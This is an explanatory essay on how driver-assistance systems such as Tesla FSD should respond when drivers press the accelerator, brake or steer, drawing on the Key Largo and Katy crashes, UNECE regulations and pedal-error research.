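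The car's failure to warn the driver is harder to excuse. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash*, the car had correctly detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space, yet Autopilot gave no alert and the emergency braking did not activate. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that she did not know why the car would ignore such an obvious danger. An alarm could have sounded without interfering with the accelerator, and it might have made the driver look up.

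The incident also shows that pressing the accelerator is poor evidence of attention, since the driver was looking for a phone at the time. Drivers who speed up are usually watching the road, so a car can reasonably treat the press as an informed decision. Cars that now have a driver-facing camera could use it to check where the driver is looking, and warn earlier when someone accelerates while looking away.

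The case is now before a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026). In September, the surviving boyfriend and the dead woman's estate argued that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot's publicity misled the driver and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By November, Tesla had replied that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, and the appeal remained open (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

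The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sided with Tesla, warning that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of manufacturers also supported Tesla, objecting to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (iFeng, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*). That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million without changing the jury's division of fault.

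The manufacturers' objection is reasonable if a driver's recklessness has nothing to do with the product. It is weaker when a system makes inattention easier and the company knows that drivers pay less attention when using it. A carmaker can't stop every driver from speeding while looking for a phone, but it can prevent its assistance system from running on roads the system wasn't designed for.

### Katy, 2026

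On 19 June 2026, shortly after 8 p.m., a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

The NTSB said in preliminary findings published on 15 July that the 44-year-old driver had engaged FSD and then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, and the findings may change. NHTSA has opened its own special crash investigation.

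Prosecutors gave more detail in a criminal complaint, which Covering Katy News described. The driver had been delivering food and switched FSD on after what appeared to be his last delivery before the crash. As the car approached a stop sign, he allegedly pressed the accelerator, and the car continued through the junction. Seconds later, on the street where the crash happened, FSD signalled left and began to steer towards the next delivery address. The driver pressed the accelerator again, gradually harder, and the steering wheel straightened from its left turn.

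He then held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds. The car reached 73 mph, hit the kerb in front of the house and left the ground. The driver had not touched the brake in the last minute, and investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from the floor mat.

The driver told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". He remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, then nothing until after the crash. The hospital found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs in his blood or urine. He denied having felt ill that day or having fainted before.

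Investigators found searches on his phone from the weeks before the crash, including "Tesla fsd not aggressive enough 2026" and "Tesla fsd too timid". They treated these as evidence that he had intentionally overridden the car's speed. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. According to Covering Katy News, a judge set a first hearing for 6 July, and he remained in jail on a $150,000 bond. A conviction would carry 2 to 20 years in prison. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* describes the case as only the second known prosecution of a driver over a crash caused by misuse of such a system.

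Prosecutors say the driver was impatient and sped up on purpose. The searches and the press at the stop sign fit this, as does the gradual increase in pedal pressure, which is unlike the sudden stamp of somebody trying to brake. But wanting FSD to be less timid in city traffic is very different from wanting to drive towards a row of houses at 73 mph. Impatience also does not explain why he failed to brake when he could see the end of the street.

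His own account would explain that failure, and the normal test results do not rule it out, because a short faint or a moment of sleep may leave no trace. The account fits less well with the steady build-up of pressure and the change in steering, although a slumping body could conceivably cause both. Before prosecutors released the complaint, Electrek speculated that FSD had more likely done something unexpected and that the driver had hit the wrong pedal while trying to correct it. The evidence since then makes this less likely, because FSD appears to have been starting an ordinary planned turn.

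The dead woman's daughter and son-in-law sued both the driver and Tesla on 23 June for more than $1 million plus punitive damages, according to Covering Katy News' *Family Sues Tesla, and Driver Despite Early Evidence*. They allege that the car failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself, and that FSD did not monitor the driver properly. The pedal data are strong evidence against the claim that the car accelerated by itself. The monitoring claim could survive even if the driver pressed the accelerator.

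Whether the driver was impatient, unconscious or confused about the pedals, the car should not have kept obeying him. FSD had already begun to turn left, so the software had evidently registered that its route did not go straight on. It also had a speed limit to compare with the driver's demand. The usual reasons for obeying the accelerator are to let a driver pull away from a stop sign with a light press or return to normal speed after unneeded braking, and neither requires full power for six seconds on a 30 mph street.

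The crash can't show how reliably a car would recognise such a situation in time, or how often a limit on the accelerator would stop a driver who was right. Nobody investigates successful presses at stop signs, so their benefits are harder to see than a single terrible failure. A sensible limit would allow small presses and reduce the power only when the speed is far above anything the street could justify. The car would also have difficulty telling a mistaken press from a deliberate one, but it may not need to make that distinction to prevent a driver from accelerating to 73 mph towards a house.

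### "Overridden" and "disengaged"

Reports of the Katy crash use different words for what the accelerator did to FSD. The NTSB wrote that the driver "overrode" FSD. *Tesla Lawsuit Filed Over Death of Martha Avila*, a CarComplaints article, said that pressing the accelerator "disengaged" the system. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) described a man driving a Tesla "operating with" its driving assistance system.

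"Disengaged" implies that FSD was off and the driver alone was controlling the car. "Overrode" fits Tesla's manual better, because the manual does not list the accelerator among the controls that cancel FSD, so the software may still have been steering while the driver controlled the speed. The wheel may have straightened because FSD abandoned a turn that had become too fast, or because the driver held the wheel, which could have cancelled the system. The complaint, as reported, does not establish which happened.

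Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reported the NTSB's findings under a headline stating that a human was steering the car, but the agency had described only the driver's use of the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding cleared FSD in this crash. The finding supports Tesla's argument that the driver was the cause, but the NTSB is still examining every aspect of the crash.

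Calling the system "disengaged" while the driver presses the accelerator can also change a safety record. The Next Web notes that Tesla claims one major crash per millions of miles driven under FSD. A fair rate has to treat miles and crashes in the same way. Suppose that drivers press the accelerator during 2 per cent of FSD miles, and that 20 per cent of the crashes happen during those presses. If the company counts all the miles but leaves out those crashes as "disengaged", its reported crash rate falls by a fifth without any improvement in safety.

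Counting every crash during an override as a failure of FSD would make the software look worse than it is, since a driver who floors the accelerator can cause a crash that the software would have avoided. The best solution is to report these crashes separately, along with the pedal position and whether the system was still steering. Readers could then see how often the software crashed by itself and how often people crashed while overriding it.

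The same record would help assign blame. In a comment on the law school's first article about Katy, Nkozi Knight argued that pressing the accelerator fully is "active human control", and that the legal analysis should start with the driver. Knight still thought it fair to ask whether the car should have braked or cut the power once it left the road. Considering the driver first and then the car seems right for Katy, where the driver's use of the accelerator was extreme. In Key Largo, the driver was only 17 mph over the limit and was relying on a system that should not have been available on that road, so the jury had stronger grounds for assigning Tesla part of the blame.

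## The brake and the steering wheel: taking control back

A driver who presses the accelerator usually wants the car to keep driving itself, only faster. A driver who brakes or turns the steering wheel may want the software to stop driving altogether, and the carmaker has to decide how much of it to switch off. If too little switches off, the driver has to work against the car, but switching off too much may leave nobody steering for a second or two.

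### What braking leaves to the driver

Almost every system obeys the brake at once, because a mistaken refusal would do far more harm than a mistaken stop. At 100 km/h, a one-second delay adds 28 metres to the stopping distance. Needless braking usually causes only a short delay and some discomfort. It can surprise a driver following closely, but the brake lights give some warning. People also brake by reflex when frightened, so requiring an extra step would slow them down when braking is most urgent.

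Braking turns off all of FSD, including the steering, so a Tesla driver who brakes in a bend has to steer through the rest of it. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, in a lane 3.5 metres wide. If the wheels returned to straight ahead when FSD disengaged, the car would reach the lane marking in about a second. A driver already holding the wheel can easily prevent that, but one with their hands in their lap would have to react very fast.

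More drivers may soon take their hands off the wheel. Amendments to Regulation 171 under discussion in May 2026 would let cars withhold reminders to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

UNECE Regulation 157 avoids this problem by requiring a Level 3 system to keep steering if the driver brakes without holding the wheel. If the driver presses the brake beyond a threshold that filters out accidental touches, the system also starts a transition demand, a formal warning to take over. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. Using the turn signal also starts a transition demand.

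A Level 2 car could follow the same principle and keep steering after the driver brakes, until it detects the driver's hands on the wheel. A driver who brakes and swerves would then not have to fight the steering motor. Tesla's rule is easy to remember, since the driver does everything after braking, but it does not help a driver who brakes in a bend with no hands on the wheel.

In Regulation 171, UNECE suggests a similar precaution for a related case at Level 2. If the driver accelerates past the highest speed limit in the country, the system may no longer assist, and the manufacturer must keep the change controllable, for example by making sure the system doesn't stop steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

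### How hard the driver has to pull

The steering wheel is harder to interpret than the brake pedal because the system turns it too. A sensor that measures the wheel's angle can't show by itself whether the driver or the system turned it, so the software has to compare the angle with the one it commanded. A torque sensor is more direct because it measures the twisting force in the steering column, and it can detect a driver holding the wheel still against the motor.

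With either sensor, the carmaker has to choose a threshold above which the car treats the input as a takeover. At Level 2, UNECE caps the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Applied at the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres.

Ordinary steering takes much less effort. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) measured an average of about 0.9 newton metres when people steered a test car within its lane at 36 km/h. A car that used the whole UN allowance would require about ten times that effort, which a frightened driver could manage but a weak or injured one might not.

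If the threshold were as low as 0.9 newton metres, a driver could switch off the automated steering just by resting a hand on the wheel. Half a kilogram of the hand's weight on the side of the wheel also produces about that much torque.

When a Tesla's cabin camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the screen periodically displays a reminder to apply slight force to the wheel as a sign of attention, according to Tesla. The driver has to pull hard enough to satisfy the reminder, but not so hard that the car registers the pull as steering and cancels FSD.

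The car can also consider how long the force lasts. A knee bumps the wheel briefly, while a driver who means to steer keeps pushing. Waiting to respond filters out the bump, but at 100 km/h the car travels 14 metres in half a second, which is a long way when the driver is trying to avoid a pedestrian.

Regulation 157 requires Level 3 systems to base the threshold on both force and duration, and to vary it according to whether the driver is attentive. The car can detect attentiveness from head movements or from whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. UNECE leaves the exact values to the manufacturer, but the sensible choice is a lower threshold for someone watching the road than for someone reaching for a bag on the back seat.

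The Level 3 off switch needs protection against accidental use too. UNECE suggests requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off. The approval audit must cover "unintentional override" as a possible driver mistake, according to the copy of the regulation published by Lexploria, a legal research site.

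Carmakers wanted precise limits before these rules existed. A draft UN steering rule required systems to suppress "excessive" steering torque so that the driver could still steer. OICA, the carmakers' international association, asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). The request was reasonable, because a strong test driver and a customer could disagree about how much torque is "excessive".

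### When the car may resist

Regulation 171 gives priority to the driver's input for as long as the driver overrides a Level 2 system. Regulation 157, however, lets a Level 3 system reduce or suppress an input on any control if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

The difference comes from what each driver is supposed to be doing. A Level 3 driver may have been watching a film, and could look up and steer into a lorry in the next lane. But a Level 2 driver should have been watching the traffic, and may be correcting a mistake by the software, such as phantom braking.

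UNECE also requires a Level 3 car to record the date, time and reason whenever it reduces or suppresses a driver's input. After a crash, investigators can use this record to check whether the driver failed to steer or the car failed to respond.

### Three ways to respond to steering

In the simplest design, steering ends all assistance. Tesla's FSD works this way. When it is enabled, the driver can't use cruise control separately and has to park to switch between the two. A driver who takes the wheel must therefore also control the speed, which is extra work in the middle of a swerve, but the driver has little doubt about what is still running.

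Another design turns off lane-keeping but leaves cruise control on. This suits a driver who steers around a pothole or a cyclist and wants to keep a steady speed. It can go wrong when the steering changes what is in front of the car. Suppose a driver has set 110 km/h but is following a lorry at 85, and steers into an exit lane. The lane ahead is empty, so cruise control speeds the car up just as the exit starts to bend.

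UNECE permits this design at Level 2 because the driver's steering has to override only the steering assistance. But if the driver switches the whole system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that keeps it moving or steering. Cruise control may therefore stay on only if the car treats the driver's steering as an override rather than as switching the system off, a distinction few drivers are likely to know.

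The remaining option is to let the driver and the system steer together. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver feels the system's steering as a force on the wheel. A motor pushes the wheel towards the angle the software has planned, and the driver can follow or resist it.

A simple version works like a spring:

*T* = *k* × (*p* − *w*)

Here *T* is the motor's torque, *p* is the planned angle of the wheel, *w* is its actual angle and *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. If *k* is 0.1 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the plan feels 1 newton metre of torque, about the effort of ordinary steering. At 30 degrees the torque is three times as great. With a larger *k*, the system guides the driver more firmly but is harder to overrule.

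This design does not need to switch control suddenly between the system and the driver, so a light touch does not abruptly leave the car without steering. But the driver has to keep pushing while they disagree with the plan, unless the system gives way.

### Testing the shared wheel

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested spring-like guidance from the steering wheel in a driving simulator, with 23 participants who had never used an automated car. The simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h until a pile of boxes fell on the road 100 metres ahead and the driver got a warning to take over, about four and a half seconds before impact. Participants did this with and without the guidance. Before the warning they were doing nothing else, reading out the colours of words on a phone, searching a bag for screws, or typing a text backwards.

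Guidance helped most after the colour task, where the number of participants who hit the boxes fell from 20 to 6. It fell from 18 to 9 after the search for screws and from 15 to 4 after typing. With no other task, it fell from 15 to 9, but that difference could be due to chance in such a small group.

Most of the guidance's benefit seems to have come from better steering once people had started to steer. With the guidance, they began about 0.3 seconds earlier after the colour task, but not clearly earlier in the other conditions.

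Lv and colleagues tested a more elaborate version with 26 people in a real car on a closed test area. Their software estimated how attentive and capable the driver was. It guided the wheel firmly at first, then made only slight corrections as the driver recovered. For comparison, each participant also took over while the motor's force faded out.

The team measured the time from the takeover warning until the driver's steering first became stable. With the adaptive guidance, this time fell from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds when participants had to stay in their lane, and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds when they had to change lanes. At the test speed of 36 km/h, the car covers about 36 metres in the time saved. Some of the improvement may come from the motor's steadiness rather than from the driver recovering faster. The team did not test emergencies.

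In both experiments, the motor pushed towards a suitable path. On the road, a driver often takes the wheel because the software has chosen the wrong path, and the same force would then push the car back towards it. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers avoided a sudden obstacle best when they had no control, though the drivers found strong intervention less comfortable. That result favours strong guidance only if the system has correctly identified the obstacle and the way around it.

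A system can also mix the driver's inputs with its own without letting the driver feel when they differ. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, gave half the control to the participant and half to software based on an experienced driver's recorded inputs. In a simulator, 32 people had to take over before or just as the car ahead braked as hard as possible.

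On average, participants kept a larger safety margin with the mixed control than without it. But they tended to brake later, perhaps because they relied on the help, and several crashed in the more urgent version. In the team's own comparison, 26 of the 32 drivers had a clearly better margin with the mixed control than when taking over alone, and only one had a clearly worse margin.

A fixed half share would still be a bad rule for a real brake pedal. If the driver brakes fully and the software detects no danger, the car would brake at only half strength. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with Regulation 171, which requires the driver's braking to override the system when the driver brakes harder than the system does.

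### When drivers take over on real roads

Laboratory studies mostly concern takeovers that the car prompts. On real roads, drivers start most takeovers themselves, according to two studies summarised by Schwager and colleagues. Morando led one and Gershon the other, and both belong to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that records how people use driver assistance in everyday traffic.

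Gershon's team studied 14 drivers using Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system, and examined 428 occasions when it switched off. They sorted the takeovers initiated by drivers into three types: strategic, such as leaving the motorway; manoeuvre, such as overtaking; and control, such as correcting the car's position. They also checked whether drivers switched the automation back on, which helps distinguish a brief correction from the end of a motorway journey.

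In a later analysis, Yang and colleagues studied 739 takeovers by eight Super Cruise drivers and eight Tesla Autopilot drivers. A computer used the recorded features of each takeover to sort them into four groups: normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. The same groups appeared with both systems, although Super Cruise is hands-free and Autopilot drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. Because the study had only 16 drivers, the groups are a better guide to the kinds of takeover than to how often each occurs.

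NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* followed a larger group of 120 drivers, who each borrowed a car for four weeks. They used steering and speed assistance together for 70,384 of their 216,585 miles, about a third, and responded well when the car asked them to intervene. The mileage suggests that taking over did not discourage drivers from using the systems, though it can't show how soon they switched them back on.

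If most takeovers are routine, carmakers should design the steering threshold for everyday driving as well as emergencies. Drivers need to be able to take the wheel smoothly when they leave the motorway and hand control back easily after steering around a pothole.

### Accidental takeovers and mode confusion

Drivers also take over by accident. In the commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, participants described 77 of their 3,335 interventions (2.3 per cent) as unintentional. That is about one every 72 minutes of driving, even though the participants already knew the system. The system controlled only speed, so these slips did not leave the car without steering. The true number may be higher, because participants could report only the slips they noticed.

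An unnoticed slip leads to mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about which functions are active. The most dangerous case is a driver who believes the car is steering when it is not. On a straight road, nothing may seem wrong at first. A car at 100 km/h that points half a degree off its lane's direction takes about three and a half seconds to drift from the centre to the marking.

Drivers need time to take over even when they are warned. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 published cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first conscious input after a takeover request. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over to real cars. Some drivers take much longer than average, and if the system switches off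 silently, they have no warning to react to.

Part of the confusion comes from the number of states a system can be in. Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 system that is "on" may be active or on stand-by. On stand-by, it isn't steering or controlling the speed, whether or not it is ready to help. A driver who sees that the system is on could easily assume that it is driving.

UNECE requires manufacturers to avoid such confusion and to show whether the system is active or on stand-by. But it lets them choose between visual, sound and vibration signals, so a small change on the dashboard might be enough to comply. At Level 3, the car must also make a sound when the system switches off, unless it has already sounded a warning telling the driver to take over. Level 2 cars should do the same whenever automated steering stops, because a driver looking through the windscreen can miss a symbol changing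 colour.

Besides issuing warnings, Tesla has released the 2026 update, which can switch FSD back on after a driver cancels it by accident. Tesla also advises owners to practise disengaging the system in a safe place without other road users. Practice would teach drivers what the brake, wheel and scroll button do in that car, but the habit could mislead them in a hire car that keeps cruise control running after they take over the steering.

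## Telling a mistaken pedal press from a deliberate one

A driver who stamps on the accelerator while trying to brake may move the pedal in much the same way as one who is deliberately accelerating out of a lorry's path. The pedal sensor measures only how far and how fast the pedal moves, so the car needs other evidence to decide whether the press was a mistake. It also has to consider the harm it would do if it decided wrongly.

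### How a foot ends up on the wrong pedal

Drivers usually find the pedals by habit, without looking, and can press the wrong one when they are in a hurry, have twisted round to reverse or are driving an unfamiliar car. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake expects the car to slow down, and pushes harder when it speeds up instead. According to Osaka University's *Cause and Characteristics of Pedal Misapplication Accidents*, the surprise can turn into panic, and the driver keeps pressing.

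Data from crash recorders, which store pedal positions and speed from the last seconds before an impact, support this account. NHTSA found that drivers who believed they were braking had often been pressing the accelerator, according to *Thousands of roadway deaths a year are due to this simple error* in the safety magazine ISHN. The agency found no vehicle defect that could explain the throttle and brakes failing together.

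Pressing the wrong pedal is more dangerous in a car with an automatic gearbox. In British data cited in UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics. A driver stopping a manual car usually presses the clutch too, which disconnects the engine from the wheels, so hitting the accelerator by mistake does less damage.

Driver assistance could plausibly make pedal mistakes more common, because a driver whose right foot has rested on the floor for twenty minutes has to find the brake from there, perhaps while startled. However, the official figures do not separate cars that were steering themselves from other cars.

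### How common pedal errors are

In North Carolina police reports from 2004 to 2008, NHTSA (2012) found 2,411 crashes in which the driver pressed the accelerator when intending to brake, or about 40 a month. About 57 per cent happened in car parks or driveways and 42 per cent on roads. The full report, *Pedal Application Errors*, estimated only 15 a month for the whole United States from the sources available, which must be far too low if one state had 40. Police forms had no code for pedal errors, so the analysts searched the officers' written descriptions.

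NHTSA has since put the national figure at about 16,000 crashes a year, according to The Day's *Know your car and stay focused to avoid pedal error*. The agency's definition in that article is wider and includes a foot that slips off the brake onto the accelerator or presses both pedals at once.

Crash recorders suggest a higher number still. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* found signs of pedal error in 4.6 per cent of crashes, after weighting the sample, compared with 0.2 per cent using the older method of searching crash descriptions. The older method probably counts too few errors, because drivers may not know or admit that they pressed the wrong pedal. The recorder method probably counts too many, because recorders can't show what the driver intended and some of the hard presses may have been deliberate.

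Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, uses the narrow definition in its 2020 notice about protective devices, *急発進等抑制装置に係る先行個別認定の追加募集について*, where a pedal error means pressing the accelerator while intending to press the brake. The Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis (ITARDA) counted 2,853 accidents and 74 deaths from pedal errors in 2024, according to a press article reposted on PBase. Japan had 290,895 accidents and 2,663 deaths that year, according to Niigata Prefecture's *全国の交通事故*. Pedal errors caused about 1 per cent of the accidents and nearly 3 per cent of the deaths.

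These figures are not comparable with the American ones, because Japanese police statistics normally cover only accidents that injure or kill someone, and count a death only if it occurs within 24 hours, as Fukushima Prefectural Police's *交通事故* explains. A crash that breaks a shop window but hurts nobody would not appear in such a count, but could appear in North Carolina's.

ITARDA's count of accidents has halved since 2015, but Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reports that deaths rose from 60 that year to 74 in 2024. The rise came even though, according to the newspaper, more than 93 per cent of new Japanese cars have a protective device. The newspaper describes these as deaths of elderly drivers, which is probably a mistake because 74 is ITARDA's total for everyone. It attributes the rise to the limited speed range of the devices, most of which work only below 15 km/h. An ageing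 population could also explain part of the rise.

Novices also press the wrong pedal, though older drivers get most of the attention. In North Carolina, drivers under 20 and drivers aged 85 or over were both overrepresented in wrong-pedal crashes, with each group's share of the crashes about five times its share of licence holders. Fukuoka Prefectural Police's *アクセルとブレーキの踏み間違いは高齢者だけ？* shows that newly qualified drivers in Japan have about 1.7 times as many of these accidents per licence holder as drivers in their nineties.

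Drivers aged 60 or over caused 46 per cent of Tokyo's pedal-error accidents from 2018 to 2022, but 72 per cent of the fatal and serious ones, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *STOP！「ペダル踏み間違い事故」*. The police suggest that older drivers find it harder to correct the mistake. In a simulator experiment that supports this explanation, Nakamura, Mamata and colleagues induced pedal errors and found that older drivers took longer to move to the brake afterwards (*Examination of accident prevention measures due to incorrect brake and accelerator pedal*, 2024).

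### Drivers who are ill or unconscious

The official definitions of pedal error don't cover a driver who faints with a foot on the accelerator, because that driver wasn't trying to brake. The danger to other people is the same, and an unconscious driver won't notice the problem and lift the foot, as someone who pressed the wrong pedal might.

If a car has established that its driver is unconscious, it should ignore the accelerator, slow down and stop, because nobody wants the extra speed. Unconsciousness is hard to detect in time. A slumping body may push the pedal down gradually, so software that looks for a sudden stamp would miss it. Closed eyes, a dropped head and a lack of steering corrections are better signs. A driver having a stroke or a diabetic emergency may be confused but still have their eyes open, and a cabin camera could wrongly judge that they are paying attention.

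UN rules allow 18 seconds before a car with an inattentive driver must begin to stop. That is too long here, because a car at 70 mph travels more than 560 metres in that time. The wait is tolerable while the software controls the speed, but much less so when an unresponsive driver is pressing the accelerator. A car should sound an alarm as soon as someone accelerates hard with closed eyes, and cut the power if they do not react within a second or so. This would also have been the right response in the Katy crash if the driver had indeed passed out.

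### What a car can use to judge a press

Drivers who think they are making an emergency stop tend to press the pedal hard and fast. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders* (2022) used this to look for pedal errors in recorder data. But people also press the accelerator hard on purpose when they pull away from a stop or cross a junction, so a hard press alone does not prove a mistake.

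MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*, a document from Japan's car-assessment programme, concludes that how a driver presses the pedal is not enough to tell deliberate from mistaken acceleration in a moving car. The programme had planned to start testing protection against mistaken presses at driving speeds in 2027, but its working group now recommends first telling buyers which cars offer this protection and how it works.

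Basic measurements of pedal use are still missing. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute is recording how fast people normally move the pedal, starting with elderly drivers, but will have no results in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The institute's companion study of real pedal errors has recorder data from only nine crashes.

An obstacle straight ahead is much better evidence of a mistake, because hardly anyone means to accelerate fully towards a wall a metre away. Cars detect obstacles with cameras, radar or ultrasonic sensors. The evidence is weaker if these sensors can't distinguish a wall from something harmless, such as tall grass or a steep ramp.

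The car's speed also helps. A driver who is parking needs little power, while one on a slip road may need all of it, so a hard press of the accelerator is more likely to be deliberate at high speed. But *Pedal Misapplication Study*, from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), examined 43 cases from a national crash database and found pedal errors throughout ordinary driving, not just in parking. Mistakes at high speed are also more harmful.

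Other recent actions by the driver can show intent. A Toyota-type system treats a turn signal, an uphill road or recent braking as a sign that the press is deliberate, according to Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents*. The braking rule makes sense at traffic lights, where a driver who has just released the brake probably meant to press the accelerator. It is less reliable in a car park, because a driver edging into a space alternates between the pedals and may well miss the brake the last time.

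A driver-facing camera can show whether the driver was looking at the gap they were accelerating into or at a phone, but it films the face and not the feet, so it can't show which pedal they meant to press. A startled expression after the car surges forward might also indicate a mistake, but a driver who pressed the pedal they intended can look just as startled by an approaching lorry.

### Current protections and UN Regulation 175

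Tesla's protection against hard presses near obstacles is called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration. According to the *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of the Model S owner's manual, it works only when the car is in Drive or Reverse, is stationary or moving at less than 10 mph, and detects an object immediately in its path. It then reduces the motor's torque and sometimes brakes.

Tesla gives the example of a driver who presses hard on the accelerator while parked facing a closed garage door. The car still moves and hits the door, but may do less damage because the feature limits torque. Tesla warns that the feature may not work in some situations, such as when the car is turning sharply into a parking space. The driver can also switch it off.

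Japanese carmakers have sold similar devices for years. MLIT recognises some that check for obstacles and others that judge the pedal press without checking for obstacles. The second type can help when the space ahead is empty, but it depends on the pedal evidence that MLIT considers unreliable. Manufacturers handle this partly by letting owners choose whether to use the device. Some devices work only with a special key, and MLIT notes that people who switch a device on accept that it will sometimes limit acceleration they wanted.

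Japan also proposed what became UN Regulation 175, on acceleration control for pedal error. It took effect on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Britain and Japan but not the United States. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要* summarises the original test. The tester stops the car 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with nothing in the way.

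Suppose a car accelerates from rest towards a wall 1.5 metres away at 4 metres per second squared, which is brisk but ordinary for an electric car. It hits the wall in just under 0.9 seconds, at about 12.5 km/h. Reducing the impact speed to 8 km/h removes about 60 per cent of the energy. The driver could hardly achieve the same reduction in that time by moving a foot to the brake.

MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026) describes a stricter version that adds pedestrians as obstacles and covers light goods vehicles. This version also adds a test at creeping speed, the slow roll of an automatic car when the driver presses neither pedal. In that test the car must either avoid the obstacle or hold back its acceleration by the moment of impact. This condition is weaker than the one for a stationary car because it sets no limit on the impact speed.

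Japan will require the original protection on new car models from September 2028, or September 2029 for imports. The stricter version will apply to new models from September 2030 and to existing models still in production from September 2032. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under either version. South Korea plans a requirement for passenger cars from January 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

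Neither Tesla's feature nor the UN rule would address a car accelerating down a residential street. At 70 mph, the car is travelling at seven times the maximum speed for Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, and it covers the 1.5 metres used in the UN test in a twentieth of a second. For most of the street, there is also no obstacle ahead to detect.

The gap affects slower crashes as well. Financial News (2026) reports that South Korean investigators attributed 109 suspected sudden-acceleration crashes in 2025 to pedal errors, and that 69.4 per cent of the accidents began with the car stationary or moving slowly. The UN test covers only the shortest and mildest version of this accident. The Korean figures seem to favour the UN approach, but a car that starts from rest may travel a long way before it hits something. At the same 4 metres per second squared, a car that crosses 20 metres of open car park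 hits the far wall at 46 km/h, with 13 times the energy it would have after 1.5 metres.

Transport Canada (2026) compared the rule with recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes and found that it would not have required the system to act in any of them. According to an earlier summary of the same research, it would have done so in a few. Fourteen crashes are too few to estimate how many the rule would prevent, but they suggest that the test conditions are too narrow. The agency plans to study obstacles more than 1.5 metres away and how often systems intervene when they should not.

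### A threshold for obeying

To extend protection to higher speeds, designers have to accept more wrongful refusals. A simple calculation shows how many are worth accepting.

Let *p* be the probability that the press is a mistake, *M* the harm of obeying a mistaken press and *R* the harm of refusing a deliberate one. If the car obeys, it does harm only when the press is a mistake, so the expected harm is *pM*. If it refuses, it does harm only when the press is deliberate, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*R*. The car should obey when:

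*pM* < (1 − *p*)*R*

Adding *pR* to both sides gives *p*(*R* + *M*) < *R*, so the car should obey as long as:

*p* < *R* ÷ (*R* + *M*)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, but usually one is worse. When a car is parked facing a wall, obeying a mistaken press could crush someone against the wall, while refusing a deliberate press delays the driver by a few seconds. If we give these harms the invented values *M* = 1,000 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so the car should hold back even if the press is very probably deliberate.

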